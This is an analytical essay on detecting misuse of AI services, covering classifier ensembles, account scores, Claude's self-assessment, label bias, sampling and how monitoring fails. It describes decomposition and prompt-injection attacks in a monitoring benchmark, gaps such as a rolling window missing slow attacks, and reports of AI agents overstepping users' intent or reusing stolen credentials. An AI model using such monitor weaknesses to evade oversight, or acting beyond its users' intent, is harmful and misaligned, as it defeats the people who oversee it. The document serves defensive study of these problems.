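All six losing stacks included Llama 8, the second-best single classifier, while every stack without it gained. A perfectly fitted stack could have given Llama 8's scores no weight, so the losses presumably came from how the second model learned to use them. Jiao and colleagues suggest that mixing model families helps, but their results for pairs don't support this. The four mixed pairs averaged 86.1%, and the two single-family pairs averaged 86.4%.

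The extra point of F1 would also make little difference in detecting a rare harm. Suppose precision and recall are both equal to F1 on a test set that is half harmful. Raising both from 86.7% to 87.7% lowers the false-positive rate from 13.3% to 12.3%. If 0.1% of real traffic is harmful, precision on that traffic rises from 0.65% to 0.71%.

Jiao and colleagues estimate that combining models doubles the computation needed to run the classifier, though the model sizes suggest that the best stack would need only about 40% more than Qwen 4 alone. Giving more weight to the layers that worked best, instead of treating all layers equally, takes less computation than adding a model by either estimate. It raised F1 by 1.3 points in both of the versions they tested and required no extra computation for training. An operator with these results should improve the single classifier before adding a second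 one.

### A stronger single classifier

Alfano and colleagues tested a single classifier, the Iris Cyber Probe, which monitors sessions using the internal activity of Reflection AI's model Beam. The probe keeps a running summary of the session, so the score for each token also reflects earlier messages. They trained it on about a million labelled passages, mostly from long sessions with AI agents, and compared it with Kimi K3, a general language model prompted to judge the text of each passage.

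They set each monitor's thresholds to flag at most 5%, or at most 1%, of the harmless sessions in a validation set. The table gives the results on separate test data.

| Monitor and limit | Harmful passages caught | Harmless passages flagged | Harmful sessions caught | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, 5% | 93.1% | 10.83% | 94.1% | 5.44% |
| Kimi K3, 5% | 72.7% | 7.21% | 92.6% | 5.85% |
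| Iris, 1% | 65.0% | 1.59% | 80.2% | 0.98% |
| Kimi K3, 1% | 27.7% | 0.85% | 64.9% | 1.22% |

Iris was clearly better than Kimi K3 at this task. At the 1% limit, it caught nearly as many harmful passages as Kimi K3 did at the 5% limit, with less than a quarter of the false-positive rate. Iris's 20-point lead in catching harmful passages at the 5% limit slightly overstates the difference, because it also flagged more harmless passages.

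For whole sessions, Iris's lead over Kimi K3 at the 5% limit shrinks to 1.5 points, which could be due to chance. Harmful sessions contained about nine harmful passages on average, so Kimi K3 could miss several passages and still flag the session. At that limit, Iris would help an operator a lot in stopping a particular reply but little in deciding whether to ban an account. At the 1% limit, Iris also led on sessions.

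Most of Iris's false alarms on passages would do little damage to innocent customers. It flagged 21.0% of harmless passages in sessions that contained harm elsewhere, but only 0.80% in entirely harmless sessions. About 96% of the wrongly flagged passages came from harmful sessions. When Alfano and colleagues inspected some of these passages, many appeared to be harmful after all.

Iris performed worse on real traffic than on synthetic sessions. At the 1% limit, it caught 92.1% of harmful synthetic sessions and flagged 0.21% of harmless ones. On real sessions, it caught 72.7% of harmful ones and flagged 1.32% of harmless ones. If 1% of sessions were harmful, precision would be roughly 80% on the synthetic data and 36% on the real data.

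A strong single classifier raises the standard an ensemble has to meet. If an operator added account information to Kimi K3 and raised the share of harmful sessions caught at the 1% limit from 64.9% to 75%, the combination would still catch fewer than Iris, which catches 80.2% alone. However, Iris needs access to the model's internal activity, which a company that builds on someone else's model may not have. That company's best single classifier could still be a text monitor.

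The bell-curve model shows how the value of an account score changes as the content classifier improves. The table assumes 1,000 harmful cases among 100,000, 90% recall, and an uncorrelated account score with a separation of 1.

| Content separation | False alarms, content alone | False alarms with the account score | False alarms removed | Correlation at which the account adds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
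| 2 | 23,400 | 16,800 | 6,600 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 4,240 | 2,970 | 1,270 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 325 | 222 | 103 | 0.25 |

The account score removes about 30% of false alarms in every row, but as the content classifier improves, the number removed falls from 6,600 to about 100. Eventually the reduction may be too small to justify keeping histories and handling appeals. The last column shows that a better content classifier also leaves less room for overlap between the two scores.

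This model assumes that content classifiers can keep improving, but they can't on requests like the network scan. As they improve on everything else, such requests should make up a growing share of their remaining errors, and account information may then help more than the table suggests.

### Claude's assessment of its own conversations

Anthropic's self-assessment system, described in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to combining content and account information. After each reply, the system gives Claude a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and adds a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation.

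On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a 1% false-positive rate. If the stronger classifier flagged 0.1% of all conversations, it would have flagged only about 7% of those that self-assessment flagged, so reviewers would need a way to choose which flags to examine.

A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), describes a nightly process at Anthropic that groups flags by organization. Accounts with several high-priority flags in one day go to the company's safety team. This method scores accounts by counting flags, so false flags add up faster for busy customers.

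The 78% and 94% figures describe single conversations, so they don't measure what the grouping adds. The grouping uses only the content classifier's flags, so it also lacks the independent evidence that payment records or device links could provide.

Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed and has helped them improve their other classifiers. 凤凰网 cites an API customer (one that connects its own software to Claude) with more than 100,000 violations involving child abuse. Anthropic reported the case to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

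This is good evidence that the new classifier makes different mistakes from the existing ones, and finding that one customer may well justify running the system. It is weaker evidence about precision at fixed recall. Any additional classifier that is allowed its own false alarms will probably catch something new, as in an OR rule, and the operator might have found the same customer by lowering an existing classifier's threshold. The size of the gain also depends on what is counted, since finding this customer adds over 100,000 cases to a count of violations but only one to a count of abusive accounts.

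Self-assessment also depends heavily on the model's strength. 凤凰网 reports a test of four model sizes in which, at a 1% false-positive rate, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest caught 96%. An ensemble built to make up for the smallest model's weakness could become unnecessary after an upgrade to a stronger model.

### Agreement with a classifier is not recall

Self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had labeled as potentially violating. 凤凰网 reported this as 78% of potentially violating conversations, but the figure measures agreement with the stronger classifier, and true recall could be much lower or higher.

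Suppose 1,000 conversations are truly harmful. The stronger classifier flags 800 of them, along with 200 harmless conversations. Self-assessment then flags 780 of the 1,000 that the stronger classifier flagged.

| | Harmful conversations caught among the shared flags | Caught among the stronger classifier's misses | True recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 580 | 0 | 58% |
| Best case | 780 | 200 | 98% |

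In the worst case, self-assessment repeats all 200 of the stronger classifier's false alarms. In the best case, it repeats none and catches everything the stronger classifier missed, but an evaluation that treats the stronger classifier's labels as correct would count those 200 catches as false alarms. The measured agreement is 78% in both cases.

This kind of evaluation penalizes the best case, which is what an operator wants from an ensemble. To measure true recall, investigators would have to examine a random sample of conversations, including some that neither classifier flagged, and use evidence from outside the conversation when the text is ambiguous.

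The other tests of content classifiers have a related problem. Alfano and colleagues took their labels from a language model that judged the conversation, and Cunningham and colleagues used language models to grade Claude's replies. If an intruder's request for a network scan looks like routine maintenance, a model given only the text will probably label it harmless. If an account score correctly flagged the intruder, the flag would then count as a false positive and lower the score's measured precision.

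## Testing an ensemble against the best single classifier

The published work lacks a test of an ensemble against the best single classifier. An operator can run one on its own traffic. The comparison is simple once that traffic is labeled, but the labels are expensive and easy to bias.

### The procedure

The steps below use the separate groups of accounts from the stacking procedure.

1. Decide on the required recall and the review budget before seeing any results. If 1,000 of a month's million requests are harmful, 90% recall means catching 900. A team that can review 9,000 flags a month then needs a precision of at least 10%.
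2. Choose the best single classifier on the threshold-setting group. The candidates should include the account score alone and any stronger content model the operator could afford. Choose between versions of the ensemble on the same group.
3. Set a new threshold for every system on that group, at 90% recall. If the content classifier keeps last year's threshold, the ensemble may win only because its own threshold is fresh.
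4. Freeze both systems and run them on the test group, which contains later traffic from accounts that no earlier step used. Otherwise, the ensemble may only be recognizing a few prolific abusers.
5. Record precision and recall at the frozen thresholds. The two recalls will rarely match, so also move both thresholds until each system catches 90% of the harmful test cases, and compare precision there.
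6. Resample whole accounts to get a confidence interval for the difference in precision.

The frozen thresholds in step 5 show the results the operator would have had in use, and the matched thresholds show which system ranks cases better. Both systems can also run on live traffic without acting on anyone. Anthropic took a similar step with its nuclear-safeguards classifier, running it on a share of real traffic after it had caught almost 95% of harmful synthetic exchanges.

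For step 6, draw accounts at random from the test group, with replacement, until the new sample has as many accounts as the original. Include all of an account's requests each time it is drawn. Reset both thresholds to give 90% recall, then subtract the single classifier's precision from the ensemble's. Repeat this 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences form the interval.

Resampling requests instead of accounts would make the confidence interval too narrow, because requests from the same abuser tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose 300 harmful requests come from 60 accounts with five each, and outcomes within an account have a correlation of 0.5. The 300 requests then carry only as much information as $300/(1 + 4 \times 0.5) = 100$ independent requests, so the correct interval is about 1.7 times as wide as the one from resampling requests.

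Resetting the thresholds in each draw also matters, because a threshold set on 100 independent harmful cases to give 90% recall can easily give 87% or 93%. In the earlier bell-curve example, where the content classifier has 17.5% precision at 90% recall, those errors would change its precision to 22% or 13%. These shifts are comparable to the gain from adding the account score, which raised precision to 23.3%. Using the same draw for both systems reduces the noise in the difference between them, because a draw with many disguised requests hurts both and some of that effect cancels.

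### The cost of finding what both systems missed

At a prevalence of 0.1%, a random sample needs about 100,000 labels to contain 100 harmful requests. If a system catches 90 of them, the 95% interval for its recall runs from roughly 83% to 94%. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, derive how the number of labels depends on recall $R$, prevalence $\pi$ and the standard error $w$ that the operator will accept:

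$$N \approx \frac{R(1-R)}{w^2\,\pi}$$

Reducing the standard error to three percentage points here takes 100,000 labels, and reducing it to one point takes 900,000. Marchant and Rubinstein also drew precision-recall curves from 5,000 randomly sampled labels for a task with about one positive case per 1,075 negative cases. The curves varied so much between samples that they were useless for choosing a threshold.

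Sampling by score band requires fewer labels. The operator divides requests into bands by score, labels a larger share of the requests in the higher bands, and weights each label by the number of requests it represents. This invented example uses 30,000 labels for a system with 90% recall.

| Score band | Requests | Truly harmful | Labels | Weight of each label | Harmful cases expected in the sample |
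|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,890 | 900 | 2,000 | 5.4 | 165 |
| Next highest | 89,110 | 90 | 14,000 | 6.4 | 14 |
| Lowest | 900,000 | 10 | 14,000 | 64 | 0.16 |

If the sample contains 165, 14 and 0 harmful cases, the weighted totals are 898, 89 and 0, so the estimated recall is 898 out of 987, or 91%. The standard error is about three percentage points, so 30,000 labels give roughly the same precision as 100,000 random ones.

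The operator needs to label requests from the lowest band even though it will probably find no harmful ones. If it skipped the band, the recall estimate would be 91% regardless of how many harmful requests the band contained. If the band contained 500 harmful requests instead of 10, true recall would be only 60%.

Even if none of the 14,000 labeled requests from the lowest band is harmful, the band's 900,000 requests could still contain about 190 harmful ones, which would put recall near 76%. A single harmful request in the sample would count as 64 and lower the estimate from 91% to 85%. The standard error doesn't reflect this lopsided risk, so an operator who has to guarantee 90% recall should put more labels in the lowest band.

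When the test compares two systems, it should assign each request to a sampling band based on the higher of the two systems' rankings. If it uses the content score alone, a disguised request that the account score would catch falls in the lowest band, where the sample will almost certainly miss it.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a sampling method that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. An item's chance of selection rises with its views and its risk score, and a small constant is added to the score so that every item can be selected. The samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples based on views alone.

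In Dobi and colleagues' simulation, this narrowed the confidence interval for prevalence by 46%, a reduction that would otherwise have required about 3.4 times as many labels. Raising the risk score to the fourth power favoured high scores too strongly. It made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a few low-scoring items then carried very large weights.

The benefit of sampling by score band varies a lot by task and by measure. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tests a classifier that finds paragraphs about wages, using 60 labels from each of ten score bands. This reduced the spread of the recall estimates from 0.034 under random sampling to 0.014, but reduced the spread of the precision estimates only from 0.045 to 0.036.

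*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) also favours high-risk cases when sampling within each band. For estimating error rates, its method was about nine times as efficient as random sampling on one set of handwritten digits, but only 1.4 times as efficient on credit defaults. It gave each band labels in proportion to its size, because the best split depends on how mixed each band is, which is unknown before labelling. An operator who repeats the test every month can estimate how mixed each band is from last month's labels. For measuring recall on rare harms, a proportional split would reduce the labelling needed only slightly, since it would put only about 1% of the labels in the flagged band above.

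Labelling mistakes distort measured recall most when they fall in the lowest band. Suppose reviewers wrongly label 0.1% of harmless requests as harmful. That is about 30 mistakes in the 30,000 labels, but 14 of them are in the lowest band, where each counts as 64 requests. Measured recall would fall from 91% to 46%.

Prevalence estimates suffer in the same way. Dobi and colleagues calculate that at 0.1% prevalence, a labeller with a 0.1% false-positive rate makes about half of all measured violations false. If the labeller's recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$ are known, the Rogan–Gladen formula corrects the estimate:

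$$\text{true prevalence} = \frac{\text{measured prevalence} - f}{r - f}$$

With $r$ at 90% and $f$ at 0.1%, the correction reduces a measured rate of 0.19% to 0.10%. But it depends on knowing a very small $f$ precisely, and it doesn't identify which labels are wrong. In the example above, it would be simpler for experts to recheck all of the few dozen harmful labels from the two lower bands.

### Labels that favour one system

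Most operators have plenty of labels from reviewing what their current classifier flagged, but these labels can't fairly test a replacement. Suppose 1,000 requests are harmful and the current content classifier catches 700 of them, while the ensemble catches 640 of those and 260 others. The labels don't include the 260, so the ensemble looks worse than the content classifier even though it catches 900 harmful requests in total.

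| Cases with labels | Measured recall, content classifier | Measured recall, ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Only those the content classifier flagged | 100% | 91% |
| Those either system flagged | 73% | 94% |
| All cases | 70% | 90% |

The existing labels make the better system look worse. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* describes the medical version of this problem, partial verification bias, in which doctors confirm positive test results more often than negative ones. This usually overstates recall.

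Labelling the flags of both systems still overstates each recall, but their ratio, 1.29, is correct. *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests* (van de Ven, Bassi and Berkhof, 2021) explains that cancer-screening trials rely on this ratio because doctors can't biopsy everyone who tests negative. The ratio can be wrong if each test is given to a different group of people and one group has more disease. Running both systems on the same requests avoids this.

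This allows a comparison that needs much less labeling. The operator labels only the requests that at least one system flags, sets both thresholds so that each system catches the same number of harmful requests, and compares the false alarms. The two recalls are then equal, but the operator can't tell whether they are 90% or 60% without also labeling a random sample of unflagged requests.

The labels are valid only at the thresholds that produced them, or at stricter ones. Lower thresholds would flag cases nobody has checked, and treating those as harmless can reverse the result of the comparison. Glueck, Lamb and colleagues (2009), in *Bias in trials comparing paired continuous tests*, modelled trials in which people got a definitive examination only if they scored high on either test or later developed symptoms. Measured recall was strongly inflated. The inflation sometimes differed between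 the two tests, so the worse test could have the higher measured AUC.

### What the reviewers know

A second bias arises when reviewers see the account history that the ensemble also uses. Suppose 200 requests are ambiguous, half of them come from accounts with earlier flags, and 30% of each half are actually harmful, so the flags don't help identify the harmful ones. If reviewers label every request from a flagged account harmful and the rest harmless, the account score will appear to have perfect precision and recall on these requests, even though its true precision is 30%.

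*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* distinguishes two forms of this mistake. In diagnostic review bias, the person who decides the true answer already knows the test result and may look harder for confirmation. In incorporation bias, the test result is part of the evidence used to decide the true answer. Both make a test look more accurate than it is.

Hiding the account history from labelers creates the opposite problem. They judge the text alone, so some of the account score's correct flags are counted as false alarms.

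The operator should compare the two systems using evidence that neither classifier used, such as a victim's report, a chargeback on a stolen card, or confirmation from the company that owns the network. Such evidence exists for only some cases, so reviewers could also label each case twice, first without the account history and then with it. They should not see either system's score. If the ensemble does better than the single classifier only on the second set of labels, the operator should check that result against the cases with outside evidence before trusting it.

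### High AUC, poor timing

Even with perfect labels, the test has to measure what the operator needs. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 synthetic transcripts of AI agents at work. Some transcripts contain a *decomposition attack*, in which the user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests. Others contain a prompt injection, delivered through a tool result such as an email.

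For each harmful transcript, the benchmark defines a *harm window* that opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when the agent carries out the overall goal. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside the window. The table shows how four monitors performed on decomposition attacks. All four use the same language model and flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts.

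| What the monitor judges | AUC | Recall | First flag in the harm window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message, seen alone | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| The intent of the whole conversation | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The agent's latest action, given the conversation | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Suspicious quotes picked from the conversation | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% |

The monitor with the highest AUC has the worst timing. Nearly all the lost credit comes from flags before the window, and some of those are reasonable. Of 21 early flags that Pramod and colleagues examined, 18 were on preparation, such as drafting a phishing email that the agent had not yet sent. Such flags are useful for deciding whether to investigate an account, but less useful for deciding when to interrupt an agent, because the same monitors also flagged many conversations in which the agent went on to refuse.

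The timing figures also overstate the monitors' performance, because Pramod and colleagues chose the thresholds on the test data. When they set thresholds on separate data, the share of first flags in the window fell by about 12 points on average, and the monitor that sees one message alone overtook the one that judges the latest action. Recall hardly changed. A lower threshold always catches at least as many attacks, but it can move a first flag out of the window, so a threshold that happens to suit the test data can inflate the timing score more than recall.

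Some monitors with a high AUC had no usable threshold. One had an AUC of 0.907 but gave the top score to 15% of harmless transcripts, so any threshold that flagged anything exceeded the 10% limit on false positives. At a 2% limit, the first three monitors in the table had no usable threshold in five of their six tests across the two kinds of attack. An account score could help by ranking the cases tied at the top, although a finer scoring scale might do the same with less effort.

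### Results by type of harm

The benchmark also shows why an operator should report results for each type of harm separately. The monitor that judges the conversation's intent had the highest AUC of the four on decomposition attacks, but its AUC on prompt injections was 0.521, close to chance. The harmless prompt-injection transcripts contain the same injected instruction as the harmful ones, but the agent ignores it, so both kinds of conversation look equally suspicious. Asking the monitor to judge the agent's latest action raised the AUC to 0.985.

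If account history improves detection of spam but worsens detection of a rarer, more serious harm, the ensemble's average result will mostly reflect spam and can hide the problem. Measuring each type of harm separately would reveal it, but requires more labels. If a system catches 18 of 20 harmful cases of one type, the 95% confidence interval for its recall is about 70% to 97%, so the operator should take extra samples of the most serious types.

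The benchmark has no account data, so it can't show whether user context would fix any of these weaknesses. A single language model wrote the agents' side of every transcript and simulated the tools.

### Where the gain comes from

If the ensemble wins, an *ablation* can show why. The operator removes one input at a time, refits the combining model, resets the threshold and measures precision again. Refitting matters because the old weights assume the missing input is there. Three versions are especially informative:

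- An account score without earlier content flags shows what independent records, such as payments and device links, contribute.
- An account score based only on the number of requests shows whether the ensemble has merely learned that abusers in the test are busy.
- Account scores shuffled at random between accounts should add nothing. If the ensemble still wins, the gain comes from something else, such as a leak or better calibration of the content score.

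The ensemble should also beat a single classifier that costs the same. An operator could spend the second system's budget on a larger content model, more training labels or a monitor that reads more of the conversation. Reading more of the conversation gets expensive quickly. A monitor that reads each message of a 70-message conversation once, at 100 tokens per message, processes 7,000 tokens. If it rereads the conversation so far after every new message, it processes 248,500, about 35 times as many.

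An ensemble can also outperform the best single classifier at equal cost. Cunningham and colleagues' production cascade cut computing costs 40-fold compared with their baseline classifier. An account score may also need little computation, since the operator can reuse it across requests. Its main costs are engineering, stored data and appeals.

### Is the gain worth a second system?

A difference in precision is hard to weigh against a budget, so it helps to convert it into reviews. If $H$ requests a month are harmful and both systems have recall $R$, moving from precision $p_1$ to $p_2$ saves

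$$RH\left(\frac{1}{p_1} - \frac{1}{p_2}\right)$$

reviews a month. Suppose the best single classifier has 8.3% precision at 90% recall, and the ensemble has 11%, with a 95% interval for the gain from 0.5 to 5 points. With 1,000 harmful requests, the single classifier produces about 10,900 flags and the ensemble about 8,200, which fits the budget of 9,000. At five minutes per review, the ensemble saves about 225 hours a month. But the interval runs from 52 hours to 342, and at its lower end the ensemble still produces about 10,300 flags, too many for the team.

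A sensible rule is to adopt the second system only if its saving at the lower end of the interval exceeds its full monthly cost. The operator can count any reduction in harm to wrongly flagged customers as part of the saving. Even if the average saving is good, the operator should reject the system if recall on any serious type of harm falls by more than the operator agreed to before the test, or if spending the same money on the best single classifier would bring a similar gain. If the second system in this example costs the equivalent of 100 hours a month, the operator should collect more labels before deciding. If it costs 400, the cost exceeds even the upper end of the interval, and the operator should not adopt it.

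## How combined systems fail in use

An ensemble can perform best in testing and still treat some innocent customers badly or miss abusers who have learned how it works. Many of these failures arise because the account score changes how much content evidence the system requires before it acts.

The table adds error rates to the earlier example in which the content threshold varies by account and the system flags any request that is at least 50% likely to be harmful. The rates are calculated assuming a prevalence of 0.1%, a content separation of 3, and scores that are independent within each class.

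| Account | Account ratio | Content ratio needed | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 20 | 50 | 1 in 400 | 58% |
| Unremarkable | 1 | 999 | 1 in 14,000 | 21% |
| Long-trusted | 0.05 | 20,000 | 1 in 1.3 million | 4% |

### New accounts

An indicator for missing history stops banned abusers from getting a clean start with every sign-up, but it also causes more false flags on innocent newcomers. In the table, a harmless request from a new account is 35 times as likely to trigger a flag as one from an unremarkable account.

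An operator who checks only precision won't notice that harmless requests from new accounts are flagged more often. About 82% of the flags on new accounts would be correct, compared with 75% on unremarkable ones, because more of the requests from new accounts are harmful. To see the problem, the operator has to measure false-positive rates by account age on a random sample of requests.

One remedy is to limit how much weight the system gives to an account being new. If the operator caps the ratio for new accounts at 4 instead of 20, false flags on them fall by a factor of six, but the share of their harmful requests that the system catches drops from 58% to 37%. Keeping the ratio and responding more gently may be better. The operator could limit a new account's volume for the first few days, or ask for a verified payment method or company identity before answering high-risk requests. Honest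 customers can usually pass these checks, and the results add evidence to the account score.

### Stolen accounts

A thief who takes over a long-trusted account benefits from its good record, so the system in the table would catch only 4% of the thief's harmful requests, compared with 21% of those from an unremarkable account. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, some recent misuse of its models involved credentials taken from companies, and such misuse is difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour.

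This failure appears in the data as a cluster of missed harmful requests from old accounts in good standing, often within days of a new device or access key appearing. The operator will rarely find the cluster by reviewing flagged activity, because the system hardly ever flags such accounts. Reports from victims and account owners are more likely to reveal it.

A cap helps here too. If a good record can never lower the ratio below 0.5, the system catches 15% of the thief's requests instead of 4%. False flags on trusted customers rise to about one request in 36,000, which is still less than half the rate for unremarkable accounts. (Real scores seldom follow bell curves this far into the tails, so an operator should check such rates on its own traffic.)

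A more direct remedy is to compare the account with its own past. If a firm normally sends 400 requests a day with a standard deviation of 50, a day with 900 is ten standard deviations above average. Growing companies also have days like that, so volume alone is poor evidence of theft. A spike is stronger evidence when the traffic also comes from a new country, uses a new key, and covers subjects the firm has never asked about.

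The operator can also track reputation for each device and key rather than for the whole account. A request through a key created an hour ago would then start with a ratio of 1, even if the account is old. When the system detects a sudden change, the operator should first suspend the new key or ask the owner to log in again, since a ban would punish the victim.

### Resellers and shared keys

Some accounts serve hundreds of people. Suppose 200 people use one reseller's key, each sends ten requests, and two of them send only harmful ones. Then 1% of the key's requests are harmful, which is ten times the overall rate, and the account ratio is about 10. That ratio is correct as an average, but it is too high for the 198 innocent people and too low for the two abusers. Banning the key would stop the abusers but also cut off everyone else who uses it.

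Shared accounts tend to be active around the clock, in many languages and on unrelated subjects. Another sign of sharing is that one harmful request does little to predict the next, because different people probably sent them. The operator can test for this by checking how often harmful requests on the same account come from the same device or conversation.

The best remedy is to ask the reseller for a stable, anonymous identifier for each end user, so that the operator can score and suspend individuals. Without identifiers, the operator should shrink the account ratio towards 1 and rely more on content. It can also suspend a single key before suspending a company. A blog post, *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, mentions recent reports of companies losing access to Claude across the whole organization, but these reports are secondhand and don't show how often that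 happens.

### When the operator can't keep the history

Banks, hospitals and law firms often insist on *zero data retention*. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that under this arrangement, the provider analyses prompts and replies and then discards them. The content classifier still works on each request, but the provider can't build an account score from earlier conversations or re-examine old traffic when it learns of a new type of attack.

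Anthropic first responded by requiring 30-day retention, starting with Fable 5. The rule took effect on June 9, 2026. Anthropic explains that it affected only organizations that had zero retention, because the consumer plans already kept conversations. Many companies, especially in regulated industries, found it hard to use the models under it.

In September 2026 Anthropic announced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it designed with more than 100 customers. It works as follows:

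1. The customer stores its prompts and replies in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys, access rules and audit logs.
2. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of that traffic for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs of stolen credentials.
3. When they detect a pattern, they send a flag to the customer, whose own staff investigate. No one at Anthropic has to review it.

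The public beta followed in November. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the flags as "Safety Cases" that contain neither prompts nor replies and can go straight into a company's existing security software. The system also looks for AI agents that go beyond what their users intended, for example by exploiting a vulnerability to get into an internal database. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, the provider runs the safeguards, so the data stay in its environment.

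The system can connect requests, which is its advantage over zero retention. Pogorelec cites an operation against roughly 50 organizations in which one AI agent delegated parts of the attack to others and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Each part might look harmless to a classifier that retains nothing between requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI was testing a similar system in August. That system sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal without showing it the underlying conversations.

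Anthropic's announcement gives no recall or false-positive rate. One gap in the design is that a rolling window misses slow projects. If the window were 30 days and an attacker collected one component of an attack every 20 days, no window would contain more than two components, so a detector that needs three would never flag the account.

Sending flags to the customer works well against thieves and rogue employees, but much less well if the customer's management is behind the misuse. Anthropic limits the service to eligible organizations, which may reduce that risk.

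The arrangement also makes the account score harder to improve. Anthropic's staff can't read the conversations, and the company doesn't use them to train classifiers. Unless customers report which flags were right, Anthropic will have to fit the score's weights on other customers' traffic, where normal behaviour may be quite different from a bank's.

### How one false flag leads to more

A flag can make later flags more likely even if the customer's behaviour doesn't change. Take an innocent customer who sends 200 requests a month and starts with an account ratio of 1. Suppose that every flag multiplies the ratio by 5 and that flags never expire. With the same content score as before, the customer's chances develop like this:

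| False flags so far | Account ratio | Harmless requests flagged | Chance of another false flag within a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.007% | 1.4% |
| 1 | 5 | 0.05% | 10% |
| 2 | 25 | 0.3% | 47% |
| 3 | 125 | 1.4% | 94% |

A customer who has been falsely flagged once has a 73% chance of being falsely flagged again within a year, compared with a 16% chance of a first false flag for a customer with a clean record. A few years later, an appeals team may see a long list of flags in the first customer's file and reasonably conclude that they can't all be mistakes.

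The system's mistake is to treat every flag as equally strong evidence. The first flag came at a strict threshold, where flags are about 2,900 times as common among harmful requests as among harmless ones. By the fourth flag, the threshold has fallen so far that flags are only 56 times as common among harmful requests, but the account ratio still rises by a factor of 5.

Most of this loop disappears if the account history records the content score instead of the ensemble's decision. A request that the content classifier alone would have passed then adds no flag to the history, whatever the account ratio was. The operator should also delete a flag when a reviewer clears it. Expiry dates limit the damage from flags nobody has reviewed. In the example, if the first flag expires after a month, the chance of another flag within the year falls from 73% to about 23%. Expiry also helps abusers who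 are willing to wait, so it makes sense to keep confirmed violations much longer than unreviewed flags.

The training labels create a second feedback loop. Suppose 10,000 previously flagged accounts and 10,000 unflagged ones each include 100 abusers. Reviewers check half of the flagged accounts but only 5% of the unflagged ones, so they find 50 abusers among the flagged accounts and 5 among the rest. If the operator retrains the model and treats every unreviewed account as harmless, the model learns that previously flagged accounts are ten times as likely to be abusive, so reviewers check even more of them.

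Random audits break this loop. If reviewers examine 2,000 randomly chosen accounts from each group, they should find about 20 abusers in each. Between audits, the operator can sort reviewed flags by how many earlier flags the account had. If precision falls as that number rises, the system is giving earlier flags too much weight.

People can also start a feedback loop deliberately. Mishra, Yannakoudakis and Shutova (2021), in *Modeling Users and Online Communities for Abuse Detection*, warn that users may notice that a platform is quicker to rule against a certain community, then report its members' harmless comments as abuse. If those reports count toward a member's account score, the next report against that member is more likely to succeed. Weighting reports by the reporter's past accuracy should help, provided reviewers judged the earlier reports without seeing the account score.

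### Judging people by their profile or associates

This abuse of reports is one of five ethical concerns that Mishra and colleagues raise about using information on users and communities. The others are crude generalization from personal traits, biased training data, privacy, and the purpose of the system.

A classifier that generalizes from a trait such as gender or race can label everything from one group as abusive, or everything from another as harmless. Judging people by their connections causes similar errors. Suppose 10% of the accounts that share an internet address with a banned account are abusive, compared with 1% of all accounts. Sharing an address is then evidence of abuse, but nine out of ten people flagged for it would be innocent.

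Mishra and colleagues give some evidence of this from their earlier work on racist and sexist tweets. A system that profiled users only by who followed whom made faulty generalizations. Adding what users had written to the network data raised F1 from 75.1% to 79.5% for racism and from 82.8% to 84.4% for sexism, mainly because precision improved. A few prolific users dominate that dataset, so the size of the gain is unreliable. Some gain is plausible, though, because a person's own conduct should correct some of the mistakes that come from judging them by their friends.

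That correction makes the privacy problem worse. Mishra and colleagues prefer profiles learned from a social network to simple traits because the profiles generalize more safely, but they note that these profiles also contain more specific information about people's beliefs and roles in a community. An operator that wants fewer unfair flags may therefore have to collect more data. For an AI service, that data can include years of questions about health, money and work, which most people would consider far more private than a list of followers.

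The best argument for using context is that it can also clear people of suspicion. Mishra and colleagues give the example of the comment "Had an accident, women can't drive it seems!", which may be a woman joking about herself or someone else insulting her. A classifier that sees only the text has to treat both the same. In the Reddit study, adding the community's name reduced wrongful flags on slurs that the targeted group had reclaimed. A verified security firm asking for a network scan also benefits when the system can use its identity. If the operator uses no account information, most false alarms will fall on people whose ordinary work or speech looks suspicious.

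Still, a platform can clear the woman's joke by looking up her gender only if it knows or guesses everyone's gender, and a wrong guess would make the error worse. Using information that customers volunteer for a clear benefit, such as proof that they own a network, raises fewer objections, as does using their own conduct. An operator should require much stronger evidence of a gain in precision before it uses personal traits or the behaviour of associates. It should also check whether false-positive rates differ by language, country and type of work.

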